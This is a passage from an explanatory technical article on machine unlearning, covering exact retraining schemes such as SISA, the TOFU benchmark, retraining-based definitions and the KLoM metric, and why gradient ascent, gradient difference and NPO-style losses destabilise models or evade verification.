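# Gradient-based approximate unlearning: why it degrades in large models and why its success is hard to verify

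## What unlearning is meant to achieve

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning concerned with making a trained model behave as if certain data had never been in its training set. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. Most of the early work was a response to European law, which gives people a right to demand the erasure of their personal data, because companies had begun to train models on that data. Other motives followed. Copyright owners want their works removed from models that developers trained without a licence, and safety researchers want models that cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also lists the removal of examples that an attacker planted to corrupt a model and of examples that have gone out of date.

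Unlearning is difficult because of how neural networks are trained. A network computes its outputs from many numbers called weights, which start out random and are improved in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, perhaps 32, and uses a loss function to measure how wrong the network's outputs are. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly. Since each step begins from the weights that earlier steps produced, an example affects its own step and, through it, every later one. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one reason why unlearning is hard, along with the random order of the batches and the lack of any efficient way to measure what a single example contributed to the weights of a deep network. A developer who wants to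 remove an example therefore has no definite amount to subtract from the weights. Restoring a copy of the weights from before the example was used would work, but the network would lose everything it learned afterwards.

Each record in a database is stored in its own place, so deleting one leaves the others unchanged. But if a model has already learned from a record, deleting that record from the training files does nothing to the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses this contrast for policymakers. Nobody can find a single training example in the weights and delete it, so "removal" usually means training a new model on files that lack the example.

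The forget set is the training examples whose influence someone wants to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Utility is how well the model still performs on everything outside the removal request. Exact unlearning means retraining, in whole or in part, so that the forget set plays no role in the final model. The retrained reference model is the one that training from scratch without the forget set would have produced. Approximate unlearning means changing the existing weights so that the model comes close to this reference, with much less computation. Gradient-based methods are the usual way of doing this. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training update to raise the loss on the forget set.

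Working from the existing weights alone may fail even in principle. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies the case in which the unlearning program receives only the trained model and the forget set. Suppose a learner sorts numbers into two classes and sets the cut-off at a training point on the boundary. If that point is deleted, the correct new cut-off depends on the next training point, which the trained model does not record. Radić and colleagues prove that a learner of this kind may have to store as much information as the whole training set to be able to handle any deletion request. Their result does not cover methods that also use the retain set, but those methods require the developer to have kept that data.

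### Exact unlearning and its price

Retraining from scratch gives a guarantee that is easy to understand, because data that the training program never read cannot have shaped the weights. But a single person's request would require a complete training run.

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to reduce the retraining each deletion requires. The developer randomly splits the N training examples into S disjoint shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange of gradients between them. The S models then make predictions by majority vote. When a deletion request arrives, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held the example, on about N/S examples. To reduce retraining further, the developer divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time, and saves the weights before each addition. Retraining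 then restarts from the last save before the deleted example was added. For a single request, slicing alone speeds up retraining by a factor of at most 1.5 on average, so most of the benefit comes from sharding.

That benefit shrinks quickly when the requests fall on different shards. Suppose K requests arrive together and each is equally likely to hit any shard. A given shard escapes them all with probability (1 − 1/S)^K, so the expected number of examples to retrain on is

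N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K.

With 20 shards, one request means retraining on 5% of the data, a batch of 20 requests on about 64%, and a batch of 60 on about 95%. Consistent with this, SISA took as much computation as full retraining in the experiments beyond roughly three requests per shard. Handling requests one at a time keeps each job small, but each takes a twentieth of a full training run, so 20 requests add up to a full run.

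More shards would restore the saving but weaken the models, because each would learn from less data. Bourtoule and colleagues saw accuracy drop by more than five percentage points beyond 20 shards, even on simple tasks. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, and requests for about 0.003% of the data, SISA ran 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of purchase records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, while losing less than two points of accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes, SISA was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of photographs with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 points. In a further experiment, starting from a model that already had general visual training narrowed the gap considerably, though the guarantee then covers only the data added afterwards.

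Bourtoule and colleagues defend SISA's narrow working range with an estimate that real deletion requests amount to about one per million items. At that rate, a dataset of a few hundred thousand records would receive hardly any requests. But the formula depends on the number of requests per shard, and a training set of a billion web documents would receive about a thousand requests in total, which would almost certainly hit all 20 shards.

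SISA is even harder to use with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, because each shard would need its own full-size model and a series of saved copies, and every model would have to run for each answer. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) judges such schemes rarely practical for current language models because of the storage and special training pipeline they require. A developer also can't add SISA to a model that has already been trained. Bogen and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama 3 405B, for example, did not go through the required training process. Anyone who wants to unlearn something from such a model without training a new one must use approximate methods.

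### Two aims under one name

Unlearning can have two different goals. One is to stop particular training examples from influencing a model. The other is to stop the model from showing some knowledge or ability, wherever it came from.

Suppose that a hundred web pages give the date on which a bridge collapsed, and the owner of one page asks a developer to remove it from a model. The developer retrains the model on everything else, including the other ninety-nine pages. The new model still gives the date, but the developer has fully met the request because the deleted page no longer has any influence. If the aim had been a model that cannot give the date, the same retraining would have failed. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the example of removing two circles and a star from a training set that has many other circles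 but few other stars. The retrained model still classifies the removed circles correctly but gets the star wrong. They propose using "untraining" for removing the influence of given examples, and keeping "unlearning" for removing a whole pattern when the forget set contains only samples of it.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) describes a hypothetical model trained on worked mathematical solutions that the developer had no right to use. If the developer trained the model to refuse those problems, a test on them would show complete forgetting, but the model would keep the general skill that the solutions helped to build. This is suppression, in which the model no longer gives the information in the tested form but still holds it in a recoverable form.

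Privacy requests concern particular examples. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". The Irish regulator's guidance, Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, lists exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal claims and scientific research. Machine-learning papers often assume that Article 17 covers trained models as well as training files, but Bogen and colleagues describe this as still under debate. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works for consistent application of the GDPR, has partly addressed the question. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data does not automatically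 count as anonymous, and regulators must judge case by case whether the likelihood of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. If a developer broke the law in gathering the data, regulators might order the erasure of the dataset or the retraining of the model, according to a law firm's summary, CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. An order to retrain would require exact unlearning, and Bogen and colleagues doubt that anything weaker would satisfy a law that explicitly called for removal.

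Copyright can involve either aim. A publisher may object to the use of a particular text in training, or to outputs that resemble it, and deleting the text addresses only the first objection. Bogen and colleagues cite an image generator whose developers left copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse out of the training data. The generator can still produce the character because it learned it from people's own photographs.

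Unlearning planted data is simply a matter of removing examples if the developer has found them all, but usually some remain undiscovered. Triantafillou and colleagues report an experiment by Goel and others in which methods that worked with the full list of corrupted examples failed badly with only part of it, because the remaining examples preserved the corruption.

Removing hazardous knowledge is a case of removing an ability, and no list of training documents defines what the model should lose. Researchers usually test for it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer-security risks, and count a lower score as success. Triantafillou and colleagues would still define success by retraining without any example of the unwanted behaviour, but they concede that in practice nobody may be able to list every example. That standard cannot be applied in practice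 to a model trained on much of the web. Yoon and colleagues conclude that this work should not be called unlearning at all, because a policy about acceptable outputs sets its goal. Researchers still use the name, and they apply the same gradient methods to both problems.

### TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors

To test whether a method removes the influence of given examples, an experimenter has to know exactly what the model learned from which examples. This isn't possible with models trained on web data. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) by using invented facts. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls their benchmark the "de facto testbed" for language models.

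TOFU is a dataset of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs written by OpenAI's GPT-4, with 20 pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. In a trial version with a loose prompt, most authors had birth years in the 1970s and books with "echoes" or "whispers" in the title. Maini and colleagues therefore fixed attributes such as birthplace, genre and the parents' professions in advance, and drew words for the book titles from a catalogue of real books.

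The facts enter a model by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned two openly available models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, for five passes over the 4,000 pairs, computing the loss on the answers only. Llama's answers scored 0.36 before fine-tuning and 0.98 afterwards on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. Since a model not trained on facts about these authors still produces answers that share words with the true ones, a score of zero after unlearning would indicate something other than ignorance.

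The task is then to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, using computation that grows only in proportion to the size of the forget set. For comparison, Maini and colleagues create a retrained reference model by fine-tuning a second copy of the original model on the retained authors alone. They measure utility on questions about the retained fictitious authors, real authors, and general facts about the world, which are increasingly distant from the forget set. Each of these three sets gets three scores, and the overall figure is the harmonic mean of all nine, which falls close to zero if any one of them does.

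The measure of forgetting is based on the truth ratio. Each question comes with five false answers and a paraphrase of the true one. The ratio is the average probability the model gives to the false answers divided by the probability it gives to the paraphrase, with a correction for length. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's across the whole forget set, and its p-value is called the "forget quality". A value below 0.05 means that the two models are easy to tell apart, so unlearning has failed. A high value is weaker evidence, because it shows only that this test found no difference.

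The design makes the problem easier than most real ones. Everything the model has learned about an invented author comes from that author's 20 pairs, so deleting the examples and deleting the knowledge are the same task, and the problem of the bridge described on a hundred web pages cannot arise. The facts are also the last thing the model learned. The experimenter already has both the forget set and the retain set, whereas Maini and colleagues say that finding the right data is a major difficulty with real requests.

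Even so, the four gradient-based methods tested did poorly. When there were two authors to forget, the models kept their utility, but no method reached a p-value of 0.05, even after ten passes over the forget set. With more authors, the models that passed the test had become unusable, and some produced gibberish after two passes.

Such results are the basis for the claim that gradient-based unlearning degrades large models. Lizzo and Heck call gradient ascent "notoriously unstable at scale". This can mean that the method breaks large models, or that it breaks models more easily the larger they are. Only experiments across several model sizes could support the second reading. A separate claim is that the checks on success are fragile, so a model can pass them while the influence of the forget set persists. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives two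 reasons for this claim. A model's refusal to answer does not establish that the influence has been removed, and a forget set assembled for convenience can omit records that taught the model the same thing.

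## The retrained model as the standard of success

TOFU compares one unlearned model with one reference model that never saw the forgotten authors. The formal definition of unlearning also takes retraining as its standard, but it compares the probability distribution of models that retraining could produce with the distribution that training on everything and then unlearning could produce. It compares distributions because training is partly random. A random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training batches, so retraining twice on the same data with different seeds gives two different sets of weights, and there is no single retrained model for the unlearned one to match.

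Unlearning is exact if these two probability distributions are identical. Approximate unlearning requires only that they be close. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. Let A(D∖F) be a model retrained without F, and let U be a model that learned from all of D and then went through unlearning. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, use a standard definition by Neel and others. A method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

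Pr[U ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] + δ, and

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ.

R can be the set of models with any property someone might check, such as giving the right diagnosis for a certain patient. Suppose 2% of retrained models have the property, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001. The first inequality then allows at most about 2.3% of unlearned models to have it, and the second requires at least about 1.7%. A method can therefore fail by leaving something behind or by removing something that retrained models usually have. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning.

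The inequalities come from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much one person's data can affect a published result. They mean that someone who examines the unlearned model can infer little more about the forget set than they could from a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues point out that other measures of distance could replace ε and δ, as long as the comparison is still with retraining. With any of these measures, the definition describes a repeatable procedure, so nobody can check it on a single finished model.

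### Closeness in weights and closeness in outputs

An obvious test is to measure the distance between an unlearned model's weights and a retrained model's, and some early work did this. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, explain why it is a poor measure. Nobody knows how small the distance should be, and two models retrained with different seeds can be far apart. Networks can also compute the same function with differently arranged weights. Each layer consists of units that combine the numbers they receive and pass on a result. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but none of the network's outputs. A layer of 512 units has 512 factorial such arrangements, so a large distance between two models may not reflect any difference in what they compute.

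A small distance from the retrained model is not reassuring either. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) took pairs of unlearned models that differed only in their random seeds and evaluated 16 models along a curve connecting each pair in weight space. In one case, the models had unlearned news articles with RMU, a method that disrupts a network's internal activity on the forget set. Scores for forgetting and retained knowledge hardly changed along the curve, but a measure of privacy leakage, on which zero means no difference from a retrained model, swung between −100 and +100.

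Researchers therefore usually compare outputs. If two distributions of models are close, anything computed from the models must be at least as close. So a large difference in outputs proves that a method doesn't meet the definition, though a small difference doesn't prove that it does.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show how much a comparison of outputs can miss. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference's outputs in both languages until the difference was close to zero. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the same outputs. When they then trained all three on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model picked it up much faster than the reference, while the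 third model was about as slow as the reference. Experiments with arithmetic gave the same pattern. The bilingual model had evidently kept much of its Korean in its weights, even though its outputs matched the reference's.

### How KLoM compares two sets of models

Georgiev and colleagues designed KLoM (KL divergence of margins) to test the definition through outputs. The tester trains 100 models without the forget set, then trains another 100 on all the data and unlearns the forget set from each. For a given image, the tester records every model's margin, which is how strongly the model favours the correct label over the others. This gives 100 margins from retrained models and 100 from unlearned ones. The tester sorts both groups into the same 20 bins and computes

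KLoM = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of retrained models in bin i and qᵢ is the share of unlearned models. The score is zero if the shares are identical. Suppose that the retrained models split evenly between two bins. If 90 unlearned models fall in the first and 10 in the second, the score is about 0.5. If all 100 fall in the first, the score jumps to about 5. This is because an empty bin would make the formula infinite, so Georgiev and colleagues treat it as having a share of 0.00001. That choice also caps the score at about 12, so high values depend partly on an arbitrary setting.

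The tester repeats the calculation for images in the forget set, the retain set and a validation set that none of the models trained on. Besides the average, Georgiev and colleagues report the 95th percentile for each set, which exposes methods that work on most images but fail badly on a few. A method that wrecks the model also scores badly, because the wrecked model's margins differ from a retrained model's. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) uses the same score to evaluate gradient ascent.

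This is feasible for a small image classifier. Georgiev and colleagues worked mainly with ResNet-9, a small network they trained for 24 passes over the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. Even so, each forget set needs its own 100 retrained models, so their nine CIFAR-10 forget sets required 900 retrainings. They also had to run the unlearning methods, testing 15 combinations of settings for gradient ascent alone.

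For a large language model, the cost is prohibitive. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. At that price, 100 retrainings would cost over $10 billion and would test the removal of only one forget set. The developer may also no longer have the original data or training setup. TOFU uses a single retrained model, and only for the fine-tuning stage, which keeps the cost low. But with one reference, an experimenter can't measure how much two retrained models would differ from each other, and so can't tell whether a small gap means that the method failed or that the seeds differed.

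### The missing targets

The lack of a retrained model also makes unlearning itself harder. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the examples to be forgotten, but the developer doesn't know how far to raise it. The right level for each example is the loss it would have under a retrained model, and finding that loss requires the retraining that the developer is trying to avoid. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem.

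The target loss can differ greatly between examples. Triantafillou and colleagues describe Feldman's measure of memorisation, which is the probability that a model trained with an example predicts its label, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. Suppose a training set includes a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model can learn to repeat this label, but a model trained without the photograph would almost never predict it, so unlearning the photograph should raise its loss steeply. If the photograph is ordinary and correctly labelled, a retrained model would probably still predict the label because it learned from other cats, so the loss should hardly change. The loss on some retained examples should also rise if the forget set held the images most similar to them. Methods that raise the loss on the whole forget set and hold it down on the whole retain set don't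 account for these differences.

Georgiev and colleagues followed randomly chosen images through an unlearning run with SCRUB, a popular method that alternates between updates on the forget set and the retain set. For many of the forgotten images, the model's outputs reached those that retrained models would give and then moved past them, at different times for different images.

Hayes and colleagues found the same difficulty in a language model, Google's PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 invented examples containing random strings, private details or false answers. After unlearning, they ran a test to distinguish examples the model had unlearned from examples it had never seen. For the random strings, unlearning worked best after two passes over the forget set. By the tenth pass, the test was as accurate as before unlearning, because the strings' loss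 was now high enough to identify them as unlearned. For the private details and false answers, the test's accuracy fell slowly as unlearning went on, so no single stopping point would have suited all three kinds of example.

Unlearning can fail even when the target loss for each string is known. Hayes and colleagues computed the average loss on each random string in models that had never seen it, and stopped unlearning a string once its loss reached that average. The loss on many strings kept rising after that, probably because the model was learning to give a high loss to any random string. At the end of the run, the test was still right more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

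An experiment by Georgiev and colleagues with a much simpler, linear model helps explain the overshooting. They fitted 400 weights to 100 random data points, with a penalty on large weights so that there was exactly one correct answer, and then tried to unlearn five of the points. Ascent on those five, combined with descent on the other 95, quickly moved the weights towards the correct answer and then away from it. The error on a forgotten point can grow without limit, so ascent has no natural end. Descent on the retained points did little to counter the ascent, because less than 0.01% of the correct change lay in directions that those points could affect.

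### Predicting what retraining would produce

If a developer had the retrained model's output for each example, they could use a method that Georgiev and colleagues call oracle matching. It fine-tunes the existing model to minimise the squared difference from those outputs, on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. Oracle matching corrects errors in both directions, because an output that goes past its target produces a gradient that pulls it back, whereas the rule that Hayes and colleagues tried could only stop pushing the output further. On the image classifiers, oracle matching came close to the retrained models' outputs with less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, but this figure excludes the computation needed to obtain the targets.

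To obtain targets without retraining for each request, Georgiev and colleagues turn to data attribution, which estimates how each training example affects a model's outputs. They train many models on random halves of the data and record each one's output for an image x. They then fit a linear formula that predicts this output from which examples were present. The formula gives every training example i a coefficient βᵢ(x), its estimated effect on the output for x. The predicted target is the original model's output minus the effects of the forgotten examples:

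target(x) = output(x) − Σ βᵢ(x), summed over the examples i in the forget set.

If the model gives the right label a score of 6 and two forgotten examples contributed 1.5 and 0.5, the developer subtracts those contributions to get a target of 4. The developer then runs oracle matching with these predicted scores as targets. Georgiev and colleagues call this procedure datamodel matching, and it came close to full retraining by their KLoM scores.

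Estimating each example's effect on the model's output for that same example was enough when the forget set was random. This shortcut did much worse when the forgotten images resembled each other, such as dogs facing the same way, because it ignores the effects of examples on one another. Real requests are likely to involve related data, such as one person's photographs or one author's books.

Estimating the coefficients takes the most computation. Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 models on half the data each, though they found that 1,000 were enough for effective unlearning. Training 1,000 such models takes about as much computation as 500 full training runs. They leave this out of their efficiency figures because a developer does it once and can reuse the coefficients. If it is included, a developer would need more than 500 separate requests before the method took less computation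 than retraining each time. They tested only single requests and suggest that the coefficients may need recalculating after many updates.

TRAK, an approximation based on influence functions, estimates the coefficients with about a thousandth of the computation. An influence function uses gradients and curvature to estimate how removing an example would change the weights. The targets from TRAK were less accurate, but the method still did better than the earlier gradient-based ones. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that even the fastest attribution methods need at least about as much computation as training the original model. Their approach also needs a separate estimate for every possible label, which is manageable with ten classes but not with the tens of thousands of word fragments that a language model can output. Because the method matches only outputs, Lee and colleagues' result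 applies to it too. A model can match every target and still relearn the deleted material quickly.

### Substitutes for full retraining

A common substitute is to repeat only the fine-tuning stage. TOFU does this, and so did Hayes and colleagues, who fine-tuned 20 PaLM 2 models with the invented examples and 20 without. *PEBench* (2025), a benchmark of invented people and events for models that handle both images and text, uses as its reference a "goal model" fine-tuned only on the retain set. These are true retrained references if the model was first trained on the forgotten data during fine-tuning, which is certain when the data is invented. With real data, the model may have already learned the same material during pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge collection of general text. The reference model would then have learned it too.

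Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) defend the focus on fine-tuning in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*. They argue that pretraining data is generally public and rarely leads to deletion requests, whereas companies fine-tune models on private records. This argument is reasonable for a hospital that adapts an open model to its patients' files, but less convincing for copyrighted books or hazardous knowledge, which models mostly learn in pretraining.

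A researcher could also test unlearning on a smaller model, where retraining a real reference is feasible. But success there is evidence about the large model only if unlearning works the same way at both sizes, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

Another option is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the data entered training. It contains no influence from the forget set, but it also lacks everything the model learned afterwards. Miao and colleagues stress this bias when the reference is the original model before fine-tuning. Even a perfectly retrained model would differ from that reference, because it would also have learned from the retained data. A checkpoint is most useful if the forgotten data entered training late and all at once. If a book's text appears in web pages scattered throughout pretraining, the last clean checkpoint may be from near the start.

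Miao and colleagues try to correct for the bias with a measure called DCUE. They pick out the words in each answer that carry the key information and record how much probability the original and unlearned models give to them. They do the same for a validation set of questions that neither model trained on. They use the difference between the models on this set to estimate how much the retained data shifted the model's confidence in general. They adjust the original model's results on the forget set by that amount, then test statistically whether the unlearned model's results match. This avoids retraining, but it assumes that the retained data affects the forgotten questions and the validation questions similarly. That may not hold if the forgotten questions are closely related to the retained data.

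They argue for such a measure because anyone who had the retrained model would not need to unlearn anything. This holds for a developer handling a real request, but a researcher can retrain a small model to test whether a method works before anyone relies on it for a model too large to retrain.

Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, drop the comparison with retraining, arguing that the retrained model is random and unknown. They judge unlearning by how little the released model helps someone distinguish the retain set alone from a mixture of the retain and forget sets. A tester needs only the model and the original data. Xu and Strohmer prove that a retrained model would also meet their criterion if its outputs vary smoothly with its inputs. A retrained network without this property might fail, so the two standards can give different results.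 Their experiments on removing data points used small datasets, including one of handwritten digits.

### The case for an explicit reference, and its limits

Yoon and colleagues accept some of these substitutes. They argue that a paper claiming machine unlearning should compare its model with one retrained without the forget set, or name the best available proxy and explain what it fails to capture. This is mainly because a score on forgotten questions has no correct value in isolation. For example, a model that refuses every question gets a word overlap of zero, but a retrained model usually would not. They want researchers to judge utility against the same reference, because if a model retrained without the forget set would also lack some ability, losing that ability is part of correct unlearning.

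Current evaluations often fall short of this standard. Yoon and colleagues note that MUSE, a benchmark built on books and news articles, uses a retrained model to assess privacy leakage but simply counts lower word overlap as better forgetting. RWKU, which tests the removal of real-world knowledge, has no retrained reference model. Some later papers use TOFU's questions without its reference model.

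One objection to this standard is that nobody can afford to retrain the largest models. Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal doesn't change because it is hard to reach, and that researchers without a retrained model or a reasonable proxy for one should make a weaker claim, such as that the model no longer discloses certain information. Another is that a retrained model may behave in ways nobody wants, either inventing an answer where it lacks the facts or giving the correct one because other documents contain it. Yoon and colleagues regard both behaviors as separate problems from removing the influence of the data.

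When the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge, however, those other documents are a problem. A model retrained without a set of virology papers might learn the dangerous parts from textbooks, so an unlearned model could match it perfectly and remain just as dangerous. Triantafillou and colleagues propose a stricter reference, a model retrained without any example of the unwanted ability, which would avoid this problem. Lee and colleagues could build such a reference because they chose the pretraining data themselves and could leave out the Korean. But Triantafillou and colleagues concede that some abilities don't come from any definite part of the data. They give the example of detecting edges in images, which a network can learn from almost any pictures.

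They also point out that researchers who work with someone else's pretrained model often don't know whether its training data included their forget set. If it didn't, retraining without the forget set would repeat the original training, so the formal definition would require leaving the model unchanged. A developer who wants a safer model would count that as failure. For hazardous knowledge, the relevant test is therefore what people can still get the model to do, whether or not it resembles a retrained one.

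## Gradient ascent and the losses that replaced it

Most unlearning methods for language models do without any estimate of how a retrained model would treat each forgotten example. They define a forget loss, which falls as the model gets worse at the forget set in some chosen sense, and reduce it with ordinary training steps. Most also add a retain loss to protect everything else. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the general form as

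minimise: forget loss + λ · retain loss,

where λ sets how much the retain loss counts. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss, which largely determines whether the updates ever settle down.

### Why plain ascent does not stop

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If p is the probability of the correct token, the training loss is −log p. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set:

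θ ← θ + η ∇L_f(θ),

where θ is the weights, L_f is the average loss on the forget set, and the learning rate η sets the size of each step.

As in Georgiev and colleagues' linear model, the loss has no upper limit, and the updates don't shrink as unlearning proceeds. Gradient ascent pushes the correct token's logit down with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The strength is 0.1 at p = 0.9, 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. In ordinary training, the same formula makes the upward push weaken as p approaches one. Under ascent, the downward push strengthens as p falls, so it is strongest on answers to which the model already gives almost no probability.

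In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) blame the same behaviour but describe it in terms of probabilities. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so tokens with a tiny probability get a very large multiplier. The two descriptions agree because the derivative of a softmax probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), and dividing this by p leaves 1 − p. To counteract the multiplier, Wang and colleagues weight each token's loss by p^α, with an adjustable α. If α is 1 and the weight is held constant when computing the gradient, the push on the token's logit becomes p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p does. They describe this as a form of early stopping.

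Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, used plain gradient ascent to remove ten of TOFU's fictitious authors from Llama-2-7B-chat. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell, utility quickly dropped to zero, and the model began to produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. Forget quality fell because a retrained model would answer questions about unknown authors with fluent guesses rather than gibberish.

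### Gradient difference and diverging weights

Gradient difference adds ordinary descent on the retain set:

θ ← θ − α_r ∇L_r(θ) + α_f ∇L_f(θ),

where L_r is the loss on the retain set and α_r and α_f are the two step sizes. A common variant replaces L_r with a penalty for changing the original model's output probabilities on the retain set.

The retain loss can prevent collapse without improving forgetting. Fan and colleagues also tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget ten authors. Plain ascent reduced the model's utility from 0.62 to zero, while gradient difference kept it at 0.56. But forget quality was far below the 0.05 threshold with both methods, at about 4 × 10⁻⁹ with gradient difference and 2 × 10⁻⁹ with plain ascent. The gradient of the ascent term still scales with 1 − p, so the outcome depends on whether the retain loss can counteract it on the weights that affect both the forget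 and retain sets.

Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, prove what happens inside a network if ascent drives the loss to infinity. They consider a feedforward network, in which each layer passes its outputs to the next. The argument has three steps:

1. The logits must grow without limit, because bounded logits can't bring a probability arbitrarily close to zero.
2. The logits are the final layer's weights multiplied by the outputs of the layer before it. If those outputs stay bounded, the final weights must grow without limit.
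3. If the outputs don't stay bounded, the gradient for the final weights must become arbitrarily large at some steps. This gradient is the product of the error in the probabilities and those same outputs, and under ascent the error does not shrink.

Another theorem extends the instability to earlier layers. These results describe a limit that real training runs never reach, and they cover only pure ascent. The evidence for gradient difference is experimental. Garg and colleagues used LoRA to train Phi-1.5 to forget 20 TOFU authors. LoRA freezes the original weights W₀ and trains a small addition ABᵀ, the product of two thin matrices. Over 1,000 steps, the overall size of the gradient reached about 100,000.

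Their remedy is to pass each entry of the addition through a bounded function φ:

W = W₀ + φ(ABᵀ).

The function φ is either tanh or a sine, both of which stay between −1 and 1. Applying φ to the original weights would overwrite what the model learned in pretraining, so the method works only with added weights like LoRA's. With the sine, the gradient's size stayed between about 10 and 100. Forget quality was 0.94, and utility stayed at its original 0.52. Ordinary LoRA with gradient difference had a forget quality of almost zero and a utility of 0.28.

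However, the model with bounded weights still differed from a retrained one. Its answers about the forgotten authors had a word overlap of 0.22 with the true answers, against 0.43 for the retrained model. The gap was wider on the news articles in MUSE. The model with bounded weights scored 0.8 for reproducing the articles' text, against 20.8 for the retrained model, and 5.2 for answering questions about them, against 33.1. Garg and colleagues count lower scores as better, but compared with retraining, their method removed too much.

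Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, also keep ascent but restrain the weights in a different way. Their update is

θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_noise − η∇L_r(θ) + cη∇L_f(θ),

where θ_noise is a fresh set of random weights, and α and c lie between zero and one. Each step shrinks the existing weights slightly, which counters their growth. It also erodes weights that hold retained knowledge, so the descent on the retain set has to repair them.

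### NPO's brake and the setting that controls it

Zhang and colleagues changed the forget loss by adapting direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training chatbots on pairs of answers in which people have marked one as better. DPO makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, both relative to a frozen copy of the original model. Their loss, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats each answer in the forget set as the worse answer in a pair and omits the better one.

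Let r be the probability the current model gives to the whole answer, divided by the probability the original model gave it. Let b be a setting that controls how sharply the loss responds to r. The forget loss is

L = (2/b) log(1 + r^b).

It falls towards zero as r does and can't go any lower. Differentiating it with respect to log r gives

dL/d(log r) = (2/b) · b·r^b / (1 + r^b) = 2r^b / (1 + r^b).

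The original model's probability is fixed, so log r changes by the same amount as the log-probability of the answer. NPO's gradient is therefore the gradient of plain ascent multiplied by the weight 2r^b / (1 + r^b). At the start, r is 1, so the weight is also 1 and the first step is the same as in plain ascent.

The smaller b is, the further the answer's probability must fall before the weight shrinks much. When the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value (r = 0.01), the weight is about 0.02 if b is 1, but about 0.77 if b is 0.1. With b at 0.1, r would have to fall to 10⁻²⁰ before the weight reached 0.02. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO turns into gradient ascent as b approaches zero.

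The table below shows the push on the correct token's logit for a one-token answer whose original probability was 0.9.

| Current p | Gradient ascent | Weighted ascent, α = 1 | NPO, b = 1 | NPO, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

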